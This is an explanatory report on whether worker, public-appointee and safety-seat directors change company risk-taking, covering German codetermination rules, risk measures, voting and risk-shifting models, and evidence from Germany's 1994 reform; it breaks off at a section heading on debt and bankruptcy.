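# Does Adding Non-Shareholder Directors to Company Boards Change Corporate Risk Appetite?

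## What non-shareholder directors are and how a company's risk-taking is measured

A board of directors is the group of people who choose a company's chief executive, approve its largest decisions and are legally responsible for how it is run. Shareholders normally elect the board, but in some countries and companies, employees elect a few directors, a government or regulator names one, or a charter reserves a seat for someone meant to protect a public purpose. A non-shareholder director here means one chosen by, or meant to act for, someone other than the company's ordinary shareholders. A company's risk appetite is how much uncertainty of outcome its board will accept in exchange for expected gain. Whether non-shareholder directors change it depends first on what a board can do.

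### What a board decides and what it leaves to managers

Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, boards guide strategy and budgets, oversee large investments and takeovers, choose and replace top executives, and set their pay. They also set the company's risk appetite and check that its mix of debt and shareholders' money suits that appetite. Managers price products, run projects and make the initial decision about when something is ready to sell, and they know more about the company than the outside directors who supervise them. A new director therefore affects risk mostly indirectly, by voting on an acquisition, a bonus plan or the choice of chief executive.

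How far directors are removed from running the company depends on the type of board. In a one-board system, such as that of the United States, executives and outsiders sit together. In Germany's two-board system, a management board of executives runs the company and a supervisory board without executives oversees it. According to Addison and Schnabel's *Worker Directors* (2009), the supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them, gives or refuses consent to certain kinds of business, and examines the annual accounts. It may not take over management itself. If it refuses consent, the managers can appeal to the shareholders' meeting, which can override the refusal with three quarters of the votes. The OECD (2025) counted 24 jurisdictions with one-board systems, 7 with two-board systems, 18 that let companies choose and 3 with hybrids.

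Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever chose them. The OECD warns that a board should not act as an assembly of representatives from various constituencies, and it expects employee representatives to have the same duties as other directors. *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that under German law worker directors must keep board business confidential, face the same liability as shareholder representatives and take no instructions on how to vote, even from a union that put them forward.

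In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. A company may also free its directors from personal liability for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. The stated aim is to encourage good-faith risk-taking. Directors may not make the company break the law for profit, but within the law they have wide discretion. Two loyal directors can therefore disagree about how much risk is good for the company, so it might matter who the directors are.

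### The kinds of director

Independent directors are the closest to shareholders. They have no job at the company and no material business tie to it, and the *New York Stock Exchange Listed Company Manual* requires the board to determine this for each of them. The NYSE requires a majority of directors to be independent, according to *NYSE Corporate Governance Standards* by the law firm Perkins Coie, though it relaxes some of its governance rules when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

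Evidence about independent directors can show what happens when people with no ties to management oversee a company more closely. But shareholders elect these directors, so the evidence cannot show what happens when anyone else gets a vote.

Employees or their union elect or nominate worker directors, many of whom keep working at the company, so their wages depend on its survival. Codetermination is workers' legal right to these board seats. A works council is a separate body through which staff deal with management on workplace matters.

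Appointed public directors are named by a government, a regulator or another public body. A state that holds a third of the shares and names a third of the board is acting at least partly like any other large investor, so the clearer cases are those where the public body can appoint directors but owns no shares.

The last type of non-shareholder director holds a purpose-based seat and answers to a mission. One example is a safety seat, a place on the board or one of its committees for someone charged with, or expert in, preventing harm from the company's products. Some AI companies have legal structures built around a public purpose, and the OECD notes that a number of jurisdictions let companies combine profit with public-benefit objectives. Such a legal form changes what directors may consider but does not by itself change who elects them.

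### The German seat rules

Much of the evidence on worker directors comes from Germany, where the number of seats depends on the company's size and industry.

| | One-third rule | 1976 act | Coal, iron and steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies above | 500 employees | 2,000 employees | 1,000 employees |
| Worker seats | One third | Half | Half, apart from one neutral member |
| If the two sides disagree | Shareholder side has the majority | Chair, normally from the shareholder side, breaks the tie | Neutral member breaks the tie |

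According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, stock corporations registered before 1994 fall under the one-third rule even if they have fewer than 500 employees, unless they are family companies.

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) requires boards of 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce, and reserves two or three of the worker seats for union representatives. Electing a chair requires the votes of two thirds of the members. If no candidate gets enough votes, the shareholder side alone elects the chair in a second round. The chair has a casting vote only when a vote ends in a tie and a second vote on the same subject does too.

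Appointing top managers takes more steps. A candidate first needs a two-thirds majority of the board. If no candidate gets one, a committee of four, drawn equally from both sides, has a month to propose someone, and a simple majority of members is then enough. Only if that vote also fails can the chair use the casting vote. The procedure gives worker directors time and some bargaining power, but shareholders who vote together still win. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act in 1979, reasoning, as Addison and Schnabel recount, that the casting vote protected shareholders' rights.

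Holding half the seats still gives worker directors much more power than holding a third. A director is pivotal when changing his or her vote would change the outcome, given how the others vote. On a 20-member board, ten worker directors need only one ally from the shareholder side to win by 11 to 9. On a 12-member board, four worker directors need three. In coal and steel, they need only the neutral member. Studies of "worker representation" can therefore cover quite different amounts of power. Most of the companies have the weaker, one-third version. Mitbestimmungspraxis (2020) reports about 1,500 companies with one-third boards and about 640 with more than 2,000 employees, outside coal and steel.

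### How researchers infer risk appetite

Researchers cannot observe a board's risk appetite directly, so they infer it from how much the company's results vary and how it spends and borrows. Every measure they use can be misleading.

The most common is the volatility of stock returns, meaning how widely the share price swings from day to day. Pornsit Jiraporn and Sang Mook Lee use it in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking*, on the reasoning that riskier policies produce more volatile returns. Total volatility includes swings of the whole market. To remove those, researchers usually estimate how strongly a share follows the market, a number called beta, and split the variance in two:

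variance of the share's return = beta² × variance of the market's return + variance of the remainder

The square root of the last term is idiosyncratic, or firm-specific, volatility. A rise in it suggests that the company's own prospects have become less certain, but a lawsuit or a takeover rumour can also raise it without any decision by the board. Low volatility doesn't always mean low risk, because a company may earn steady profits for years from a business with a small chance of ruin. The measure also can't be calculated for companies without listed shares, because they have no share price.

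For those, researchers can use the variation in profits, often measured as the standard deviation of the ratio of profit to assets over several years. A rise means profits have become less steady. But five years of accounts give only five annual figures, and accountants can smooth them. A company that openly writes off a large loss all at once looks riskier than one that hides the loss.

Spending reflects a company's decisions more directly. Research has uncertain results, so a rise in research spending usually counts as more risk-taking. Capital spending, on plant and equipment, is harder to interpret because it can raise or lower risk. Building a factory in an untested market is a gamble, while replacing a worn-out boiler reduces the chance of a breakdown. Research spending can also include work that lowers risk, such as testing a product for defects. A cut in either kind of spending may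 mean that the board has become more cautious, or only that the company has run out of good projects.

Operating leverage is the share of costs that stay fixed when sales fall. Suppose two companies each have sales of 100 and a profit of 10. The first has fixed costs of 20 and variable costs of 70; the second has fixed costs of 60 and variable costs of 30. If sales drop by 10%, the first company's profit falls to 7 and the second's to 3. A rise in operating leverage makes profits more sensitive to falling sales, but it doesn't necessarily mean the board wanted more risk, because the board may have promised not to lay people off, which makes wages a fixed cost.

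Financial leverage, the share of a company's funding that is debt, is probably the easiest measure to misread, because debt increases shareholders' risk but more of it can also accompany a safer business. Suppose a business has assets of 100, whose value can rise or fall by 10 in a year. Without debt, its shareholders gain or lose 10%. With debt of 50, the shareholders' stake is only 50, so the same change is a gain or loss of 20% (ignoring interest). A steadier business, whose assets of 100 move by only 4, can carry debt of 60 and its shareholders will still gain or lose just 10%, because 4 is a tenth of the remaining 40. Lenders know this and offer more credit to steadier companies. A study that finds higher leverage after a change in the board therefore needs another measure to tell whether the board became bolder or the company became more creditworthy.

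Banks have measures of their own. Bank capital is shareholders' money as a share of assets, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. A rise normally makes the bank safer, but a bank may also be raising capital because its loans have become more dangerous. One common index, the Z-score, puts capital and profits together:

Z = (profit/assets + capital/assets) ÷ standard deviation of profit/assets

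Suppose a bank's profits average 1% of assets, with a standard deviation of 2%, and its capital is 9% of assets. Its Z-score is 5, which means profits would have to fall five standard deviations below their average to wipe out its capital. A higher Z-score means less risk.

Bad loans, meaning loans on which borrowers have stopped paying, reflect risk that a bank took some years earlier. Their share of all loans can fall during a lending boom just because the bank is adding new loans that haven't had time to fail. The share can also rise because supervision has improved, as when a stricter board makes managers admit to losses they had been hiding.

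### Firm risk and external harm

All of these measures concern firm risk, the variation in the company's own returns or profits. They do not measure external harm, which is loss that falls on people outside the company and that the company does not fully pay for. Firm risk and external harm can move in opposite directions. A small drug developer that depends on one compound has very high firm risk, but if the compound doesn't work, the loss falls mostly on its investors. A chemical plant that skips a filter to save money may report steadier profits while its pollution makes neighbours ill.

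Limited liability widens the gap, since shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. Suppose a company worth $100 million sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. Even if a court would order full compensation, the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. A board that carefully protected the company's money could still approve the product.

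The OECD points policymakers to rules that make companies bear the costs they impose on others, and it does not expect directors to resolve major environmental and social problems through their duties alone. Board seats for workers, public officials or safety experts are sometimes meant to help solve these problems from inside the company, but a fall in stock volatility is weak evidence that they do.

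### Why boards cannot simply be compared

Comparing the risk of companies that have many worker or independent directors with the risk of those that have few can mislead, because companies, or their shareholders, choose many of their directors. A company in a shaky industry may recruit respected outsiders to reassure investors, and the comparison would then seem to show that outsiders cause risk. As Jiraporn and Lee write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the best test would be a randomised experiment, but researchers cannot tell companies whom to put on their boards. Laws can sometimes require companies to appoint certain kinds of directors, and two research designs use such laws.

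Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in companies affected by a rule with the change in unaffected companies. Jiraporn and Lee, for instance, used the US reforms around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forced some companies to add independent directors while others already had enough. In an invented example, volatility falls from 40% to 34% in the companies that had to change and from 38% to 35% in the rest. Volatility fell by 6 percentage points in the first group, but 3 of those points would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to do so. A recession or a second reform that hits one group harder will distort the estimate.

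Regression discontinuity compares companies just above and just below a legal cut-off, such as the German one at 2,000 employees. Suppose debt provides an average of 30% of funding at companies with 1,900 to 2,000 employees and 31% at those with 2,001 to 2,100. The one-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect of the extra worker seats. Comparing all companies below the cut-off with all those above it might show a larger gap, such as 25% against 35%, but that would be weak evidence of an effect because big companies differ from small ones in many other ways. In practice, researchers fit a trend on each side and measure the jump between the two at the cut-off. The estimate applies only to companies near that size, and it is unreliable if companies hold down their headcount to stay below the cut-off or if other rules start at the same point.

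Estimates also depend on whether companies obey the law. *Drittelbeteiligung im Aufsichtsrat* (2009) found that about 40% of German manufacturers organised as private limited companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees had no supervisory board, although the law required one. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) counted more than 800 companies that unlawfully ignore the one-third rule. Researchers can correct for this if they know how many companies actually add worker directors when they cross 500 employees. If crossing that threshold raises the share of companies with worker directors from zero to 60%, and the average debt share jumps by 3 percentage points, the effect on the companies that complied is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points. A study that assumed every company above the threshold had worker directors would report 3 points.

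## Why a new director might change a vote on risk, in theory

A new director may want different things from the other directors, cast the deciding vote on a close question, change what the board knows, or simply be one more person who has to agree. One invented company can illustrate all four.

### A gamble with other people's money

The company owes its lenders 100, due in a year, and must choose between two plans. The safe plan will leave it with assets of 120. The risky plan will leave 180 or 40, with equal chances. (These amounts are what remains after the company has paid its wages.) Lenders have the first claim on the assets, and because of limited liability shareholders never have to put in more money:

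shareholders' payoff = assets − 100, or zero if the assets are less than 100

lenders' payoff = 100, or all the assets if they are less than 100

A worker's job is worth 10 if the company survives. If it fails, the worker gets 2, from unemployment benefit and a worse job elsewhere.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan succeeds | Risky plan fails | Risky plan on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 120 | 180 | 40 | 110 |
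| Shareholders | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Lenders | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| One worker | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The risky plan leaves 10 less on average but doubles what shareholders can expect. Economists call this risk-shifting, because shareholders gain from a gamble when someone else bears part of the loss. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) show that the shareholders' gain equals the amount taken from lenders minus the company's loss in total value. Here, that is 30 minus 10, or 20. They compare the situation to playing poker on borrowed money with very little of one's own at stake. A director who cares only about shareholders should vote for the risky plan, and one who cares about the worker should vote against it.

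The conflict depends on how much the company owes. If it owed 50, shareholders would get 70 from the safe plan and an average of 65 from the risky one, so they would side with the worker. They would prefer the risky plan only if the debt were above 60. Worker directors should therefore make the most difference to risk in companies that borrow heavily, such as banks, which borrow more heavily than almost any other business.

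Lenders who expect the company to choose the risky plan will pay only 70 today for a promise of 100 (ignoring interest). An owner who sells the debt at that price and keeps the shares has 70 + 40 = 110, but would have had 120 if lenders had believed a promise to choose the safe plan. As Jensen and Meckling point out, the owner bears this loss and so has a reason to restrict his or her own later choices. Loan contracts can limit dividends and further borrowing, but to rule out every gamble they would have to cover most of what the company does, and lenders would almost have to manage it themselves.

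A director who reliably votes against risky projects might reassure lenders. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) mentions that if worker directors prefer safer projects, lenders may charge less interest and the company may be able to borrow more. The argument is weaker for banks, because depositors with a government guarantee have little reason to demand higher interest when the bank takes more risk.

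### Workers and managers have only one job

The worker in the example loses 4 on average from the risky plan. Many workers would dislike it even if they lost nothing on average, because they can't work for twenty employers at once the way an investor can hold shares in twenty companies.

Suppose the company offers a bonus, so that the worker gets 18 if the risky plan succeeds and still 2 if it fails. The average is now 10, the same as under the safe plan. Dislike of risk is commonly represented by assuming that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. The risky plan is then worth only as much to the worker as a certain 8. The company would have to offer about 24 for success before the worker valued the two plans equally.

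In *Labor Participation in Corporate Policy-Making Decisions*, Benelli, Loderer and Lys (1987) predicted that companies whose workers share control and want to maximise their own wealth would make safer investments, borrow less, pay smaller dividends, pay higher and steadier salaries, and use more capital-intensive production methods.

The prediction about borrowing is the least certain. Worker directors may oppose debt because it makes failure more likely, but lenders may be willing to provide more. Jäger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on unions, add that shareholders may have the company borrow more because workers can't bargain for money already promised to lenders.

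Managers' careers also depend on one company. Jensen and Meckling note that managers may avoid raising the chance of bankruptcy, even when shareholders would gain, if they earn more than they could elsewhere, have skills that are useful only in that company, or would struggle to find another job. In the example, a salaried chief executive might well prefer the safe plan, while one with many share options might prefer the risky one.

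An independent director who sides with shareholders will push for more risk if managers are more cautious than shareholders want, and for less if managers are reckless, perhaps because they want to run a bigger company. In a heavily indebted bank, a director who oversees managers well on shareholders' behalf could encourage more gambling at the expense of depositors or the state.

A public director's position depends on what the appointing body wants. If the state has guaranteed the lenders' 100, it expects to lose 30 from the risky plan, so its appointee should oppose the plan. But a minister who wants more lending or more jobs before an election may appoint someone who favours expansion.

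### How bargaining power affects investment

The best-known argument against worker directors concerns how much a company invests, not how risky those investments are. In a passage on codetermination from *Rights and Production Functions* (1979), quoted by Jäger and colleagues, Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers who gained control of a company would start "eating it up", turning its assets into consumption or personal property. Investors would then stop providing capital, leaving the country with less capital and lower wages.

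The theory of hold-up is a later, more formal version of this argument. A company buys a machine and then bargains over wages, when it can no longer get all its money back. Workers can then demand part of what the machine earns. A company that expects this may not buy the machine.

In the basic model that Jäger and colleagues present, workers get a share φ of whatever the two sides gain by continuing to work together. The company will buy a machine only if

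output ≥ cost + (cost − resale value) × φ/(1 − φ)

where output means what the machine earns after workers have received the wage they could get elsewhere. Take a machine that costs 100 and could be resold for 60. If φ is 0.2, it has to earn 110. If φ is 0.5, it has to earn 140. A machine that earns 130 is worth buying, but the company will refuse it in the second case: workers would take half of the 70 by which output exceeds the resale value, leaving the company with 95 for an outlay of 100. If worker directors raise φ, investment should fall.

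The prediction reverses if worker directors also get a say in whether to buy the machine. They would vote for it because they expect to get 35 from it. They would vote for any machine that earned more than its resale value of 60, since they don't pay the purchase price. One that cost 100 and earned only 80 would still bring them 10. Jäger and colleagues show that giving workers more power over investment can raise it to the efficient level or beyond. Theory alone therefore doesn't predict whether worker seats should raise or lower capital spending.

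The same example bears on whether the law should require companies to give workers board seats. Jensen and Meckling argued that the arrangement must be inefficient because companies hardly ever adopt it voluntarily. But when the company buys the machine that earns 130, workers gain 35 and shareholders lose 5. Shareholders would refuse to give up control even though the two groups together gain 30.

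Kim, Maug and Schneider (2013), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, recount an argument by the economists Levine and Tyson. Companies that give workers a say tend to pay them more equally, and so lose their best people to companies that don't. This discourages any company from going first, even if all would be better off with worker representation. Kim and colleagues doubt how far this applies to Germany, where many competing firms are exempt from codetermination.

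### When job security makes profits less steady

Worker directors can also increase firm risk while trying to reduce the risk to workers. Kim and colleagues start from an old idea in labour economics that investors with many holdings can bear risk more easily than workers can, so a company can sell its workers a kind of insurance by keeping them on in bad times in return for lower pay.

Workers accept the lower wage, buy houses near the factory and learn skills that no other employer needs before they know whether the company will keep its promise in a recession. According to Kim and colleagues, worker directors who hold half the board seats can make the company keep it.

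A hypothetical company has sales of 200 in a good year and 150 in a bad one. Its non-wage costs are 40 in either year. It pays 100 in wages in a good year, and in a bad year it lays people off and pays 70.

| | Profit in a good year | Profit in a bad year | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in bad years (payroll 100 or 70) | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Jobs guaranteed (payroll always 85) | 75 | 25 | 50 |

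The guarantee costs neither side anything on average, but it makes the difference between good and bad years two and a half times as large. Operating leverage therefore rises even though no director has become more willing to take risks. Kim and colleagues predict that companies with parity representation will pay lower wages, suffer larger falls in profit and share value when their industry is hit, and sell more assets in bad times to meet the payroll. If they are right, worker directors could appear to increase risk in a study that measures only the volatility of profits, but to reduce it in a study of the projects the same companies choose.

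Insurance may also change what workers want. If unemployment benefit and a quick new job were worth 9 to the worker in the first example, instead of 2, the risky plan would leave that worker only half a unit worse off on average. A promise from the company itself helps less here, because it is worth nothing once the company has failed. Workers with such a promise have reason to accept an uneven year but still fear bankruptcy.

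Owning shares also makes a worker more willing to accept risk. The risky plan costs the worker 4 on average and brings shareholders an extra 20, so a worker who owned a fifth of the shares would break even, and one who owned more would gain. Employees with large shareholdings, as at some AI companies, may therefore vote less cautiously than the worker in the theory.

### Why harm to outsiders hardly enters anyone's sums

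Now suppose the risky plan also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 of damage to people outside the company. The chance is the same whether or not the plan succeeds commercially. If the accident happens, a court orders full compensation, and the victims share the company's assets with the lenders in proportion to what each is owed.

The expected harm is 10, equal to the difference in value between the two plans. But the company has at most 180, and on average 110, to pay for it. The shareholders' expected payoff falls from 40 to 39.6, the lenders' from 70 to 69.4, and the worker's from 6 to 5.96. Victims can expect to recover about 1 of the 10 and bear the other 9. Jensen and Meckling write, in a discussion of company debts, that limited liability "does not eliminate the basic risk, it merely shifts it". Lenders can charge for the risk that shareholders shift to them, but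 people who live downwind of a factory usually can't.

A filter that prevented the accident and cost 2 would be well worth its cost to society. But it would cost shareholders 1 in expected payoff and save them only about 0.4, so a board that considered only shareholders would reject it. Lenders would also lose. The worker would gain 0.04 and pay nothing, unless the cost came out of wages, and so would have a weak reason to vote for the filter. Workers who handle the chemicals or live nearby have a much stronger reason.

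Caution about the company can lead a director to support the more harmful plan. If the accident risk belonged to the safe plan, perhaps because that plan keeps an old plant running, the worker would still vote for it, expecting 9.92 from it and 6 from the risky plan. Of these directors, only one with a duty to people outside the company, such as the holder of a safety seat, would count the full 10.

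### When an extra vote changes the result

Different preferences matter only if they can change the outcome. Suppose a board of nine decides by majority, with six directors elected by shareholders and three by workers, and the worker directors all oppose a risky plan. If all six shareholder directors support the plan, it passes by 6 to 3, and if five do, it passes by 5 to 4. In both cases it would also have passed without the worker directors. If the shareholder directors split 4 to 2 in favour, the worker directors change the outcome, because the plan fails by 5 to 4 instead of passing.

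How often this happens depends on how much the shareholder directors disagree. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of supporting the plan, they will split exactly 4 to 2 in its favour about 10% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, that rises to about 31%. Real directors read the same papers and often answer to the same large shareholder, so their votes are not fully independent and a narrow split is probably rarer. One-third representation should therefore matter most where ownership is dispersed and the decision is contested. The effect should be larger with parity representation.

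A single safety director on a board of nine is in a weaker position. The director's vote decides the outcome only if the other eight split 4 to 4, which happens less than 0.5% of the time if each has a 90% chance of supporting the plan, and 23% of the time if each has a 60% chance.

The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that worker directors don't shift high-level decisions much, because they are usually a minority and often defer to the shareholder side, knowing that workers benefit when the company does well. Jäger and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that German supervisory boards with worker directors make most decisions unanimously, and suggest that being outnumbered may encourage worker directors to be moderate and seek agreement.

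Unanimous votes are hard to interpret. A chief executive who expects to lose by 5 to 4 will probably change the plan before the meeting or never propose it. The minutes would then show no disagreement, even though the worker directors had decided the matter.

Worker directors may also ally with management. Jäger and colleagues describe the possibility that managers and workers together keep cash inside the company, or invest it in growth, when shareholders would rather have it as dividends. Managers and workers both want the company to survive, and both tend to gain when it grows. The company could end up with a large cushion against failure and some expensive, badly chosen projects.

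### What the board gets to know

A director without a decisive vote can still change the result by changing the other directors' minds. In the example, shareholders prefer the risky plan as long as its chance of success is above 25%, since a 25% chance of 80 is worth 20, the same as the safe plan. Suppose the board has been told that the chance is 50%, but a worker director from the factory knows that the new product fails four tests out of five. If the other directors believe this and lower their estimate to 20%, the shareholders' expected payoff from the risky plan falls to 16, and all six shareholder directors should vote for the safe plan out of self-interest.

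If the chance of success were really 90%, the risky plan would be worth 72 to shareholders and would leave assets of 166 on average, but the worker would still get only 9.2 instead of 10. A worker director who knew the true chance would therefore have a motive to keep quiet. Other directors have reason to discount warnings from someone who would oppose the plan anyway, and this may limit how much a worker or safety director can achieve by persuasion.

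Worker directors can also pass information from the board to the workforce. Managers who want to hold down wages have a motive to exaggerate the company's troubles, so workers may not believe them even when the troubles are real. Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker directors who have seen the figures can make bad news believable. Workers who trust the figures may accept a pay cut in a real crisis, which would make the company less likely to fail.

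But a board that monitors more may learn less. In a model by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, a chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also gives it better grounds to interfere. If the directors are tough monitors, the chief executive may prefer to say little, so shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, add that chief executives may protect their position by choosing complex projects that they understand much better than the board. Shareholders may respond by appointing mostly advisers to the board.

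New directors could make a board take more risk or less, because directors may reject good projects if they know they lack information and approve bad ones if they don't. The risks of complex projects are harder for outsiders to see, though such projects are not always riskier. It is easier to predict which new directors will be useful. Those with their own sources of information, such as plant employees or a safety expert with access to test results, depend less on what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

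### Why groups avoid extremes

A new director might affect risk even if all the directors had the same goal and access to the same information, because people make mistakes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee whose members share a goal but judge projects imperfectly. Each member is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, and the committee accepts a project if enough members approve it.

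Suppose each member of a nine-person board approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and members make their mistakes independently.

| Votes required | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

If the board requires seven votes, it approves almost no bad projects but rejects more than half of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project picked at random would on average break even. The board should require fewer votes if most projects are good, and more if bad ones are very costly. A company that could do great damage with one mistake might therefore want a rule that would be too strict for a company whose mistakes do little harm.

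Adding directors makes a board more demanding only if the number of required votes also rises, or if the board customarily waits until everyone agrees. If five votes are enough on a board of nine and remain enough on a board of eleven, projects will pass more easily. If the board waits for everyone to agree, even a lone safety director could delay a project.

Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, also argue that concentrating power makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Good managers are more likely than bad ones to choose good successors. If a good manager chooses well 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, then in the long run two thirds of managers will be good, whether one boss fills two posts or two independent managers each choose their own successor. But under the single boss, both managers will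 be good 48% of the time and both will be bad 15% of the time, compared with 44% and 11% under the independent two.

Cheng (2008) reasons similarly about board size in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, arguing that larger boards have to compromise more and should therefore make less extreme decisions. Researchers can test this by comparing how much profits, share prices and research budgets vary at companies with large boards and at those with small ones.

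Averaging works best when people's mistakes differ. If each director's preferred spending on a project has a standard deviation of 30 around the right amount, the average of nine independent opinions has a standard deviation of only 10. If each pair of opinions has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 22. A ninth director with the same career as the other eight adds little, but one from the shop floor or a safety laboratory may add more. That would make the board's decisions less extreme, but not necessarily more cautious, because a mixed board can also persuade a timid chief executive to take a risk.

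### Predictions

The table shows which way each kind of seat should move three outcomes, compared with a board without that seat. "Project risk" means the riskiness of the plans the board approves.

| Seats | Project risk | Swings in profit | External harm | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one third | None or slightly lower | Little change | Little change | Heavy debt; divided shareholders |
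| Workers, half | Lower, unless workers have good outside insurance or many shares | Higher in downturns if the seats protect jobs | Little change, unless workers are exposed themselves | Heavy debt; industries with frequent layoffs |
| Independent directors, majority | Higher if managers are timid, lower if they are reckless | Same direction as project risk | Little change | Managers whose interests differ most from shareholders' |
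| Appointed public directors, a few | Lower if the state pays for failures, higher if it wants expansion | Same direction as project risk | Lower only if their task includes it | Banks with state guarantees |
| Safety director, one | Little change | Little change | Lower if the director has facts that persuade others, or a pivotal vote | Close votes; boards that seek unanimity |

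## Worker directors: what happened when the law changed

Researchers can treat three changes to the law on worker directors as experiments, two in Germany and one in Finland. Germany's 1994 reform lets them compare boards with no worker directors to boards where worker directors hold a third of the seats. Germany's 1976 act raised the workers' share of seats at large companies from a third to a half. Finland's 1991 law mainly gave workers a chance to be heard rather than voting power. Few of the resulting studies set out to measure risk, so most of their evidence on it is indirect and comes from investment, debt, wages and layoffs.

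### The German reform of 1994

Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had only a few employees, unless a single family owned the whole company. The government wanted to drop this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees because private limited companies of that size had never had to follow it. The opposition, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep it. In late May the two sides compromised. Corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 would be exempt until they had more than 500 employees, while older ones would have to follow the rule permanently.

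Jäger and colleagues compare corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. The comparison would mislead if founders had waited for the new rule, but parliament passed the law within weeks of the compromise, and the number of new corporations did not jump after the cut-off. The mix of industries in the companies studied did not change detectably either. An older company can't avoid having worker directors by re-registering as a new stock corporation, and a new one with 500 employees or fewer isn't allowed to add them even if it wants to. Among listed companies below that size, workers held about 30% of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3% in those founded afterwards.

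Older companies might still differ because they have had longer to grow or started at a different point in the business cycle. The 2019 version of the study removes such differences with a second comparison, using private limited companies, whose rules did not change:

effect = (older − younger stock corporations) − (older − younger limited companies)

As a check, Jäger and colleagues repeated the calculation for imaginary reforms in 1998 and 2002. They found no comparable jump in capital.

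Most of the companies are small, and only 12% of the stock corporations have listed shares, so the study cannot use stock volatility to measure risk. About 12% grow past 500 employees and have worker directors regardless of when they were founded. Correcting for this would raise the estimates by about 14%. The financial data mostly begin around 2000, so the study shows how companies turn out when they have had worker directors from the start. Requiring an existing company to add worker directors might have different effects.

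The 2019 version covers debt, profits and investment. The version published in 2021 focuses on wages and uses a smaller sample of western German companies linked to social security records. The table gives the 2019 estimates that matter most for risk. An effect counts as clear if zero falls outside the range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, since that range usually contains the true value.

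| Outcome | Effect of one-third worker seats | Clear? | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, averaged over the first 20 years | 3.6 percentage points lower | No | Direct |
| Interest paid as a share of debt | 3 to 5 points lower, from 17% | Mostly not | Indirect, through lenders' judgement |
| Debts as a share of assets | Slightly lower | No | Ambiguous |
| Fixed assets | 54% to 60% higher | Yes | Ambiguous |
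| Net income as a share of assets | About 2 points higher | No | None, since it is an average level |

### More capital, and why it contradicts the hold-up prediction

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and patents. The estimated increase in fixed assets is very large but imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as about 6%. In the published version, which has a smaller sample, the estimates run from 54% to 73%, but the margin of error includes zero. Jäger and colleagues have firmer evidence that fixed assets per worker rose, and the increase is clear when they compare companies within the same industry and year.

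A minority of companies with a lot of capital account for much of the increase. In the 2019 version, worker seats raised a company's chance of owning more than about €7 million of fixed assets by 8 percentage points, and a quarter of the younger corporations owned that much. In a ranking of all companies from 1 to 100 by fixed assets, the average company with worker directors moved up only about five places. The typical company therefore probably increased its investment by much less than the headline figure.

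Even a small increase in investment is hard to reconcile with hold-up, in which worker directors raise workers' share of the gains and owners respond by buying fewer machines. Jäger and colleagues find neither effect. They estimate each company's pay premium, which is how much more it pays than other companies would pay the same people. Worker seats raised the premium by 0.4% to 1.1% in the more precise estimates, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 4%.

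They also test directly whether workers with board representation capture more of what their company earns. Value added is a company's sales minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms. Among companies without worker directors, those with 10% more value added per worker had pay premiums about 0.7% higher. Among companies with worker directors, the figure was about 0.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

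The results better fit the version of the theory in which workers also help decide what to buy. Berthold Huber, a union leader and worker representative on the board of Siemens, said in 2004 that the aim was to safeguard the company "through investments and innovations". Directors naturally describe their own goals favourably, but the companies' accounts are consistent with his description.

None of this proves that the companies took more or less risk, because extra capital can fund a gamble or make an existing business safer. Companies also have to pay for machines when sales are poor, so even a cautious purchase can make profits less steady. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that worker directors may just have helped managers build bigger companies with money that shareholders would have preferred as dividends. The accounts contain no dividend figures to check this.

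If the extra capital were mostly wasted, companies with worker directors should produce little more per worker than companies without them. In the 2019 version, their value added per worker was roughly a fifth higher, though with a wide margin of error. In the published version, it was between 2% and 8% higher, with standard errors of 11% to 12%, which is too imprecise to show whether the extra capital was mostly wasted.

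### Debt, profits and bankruptcy

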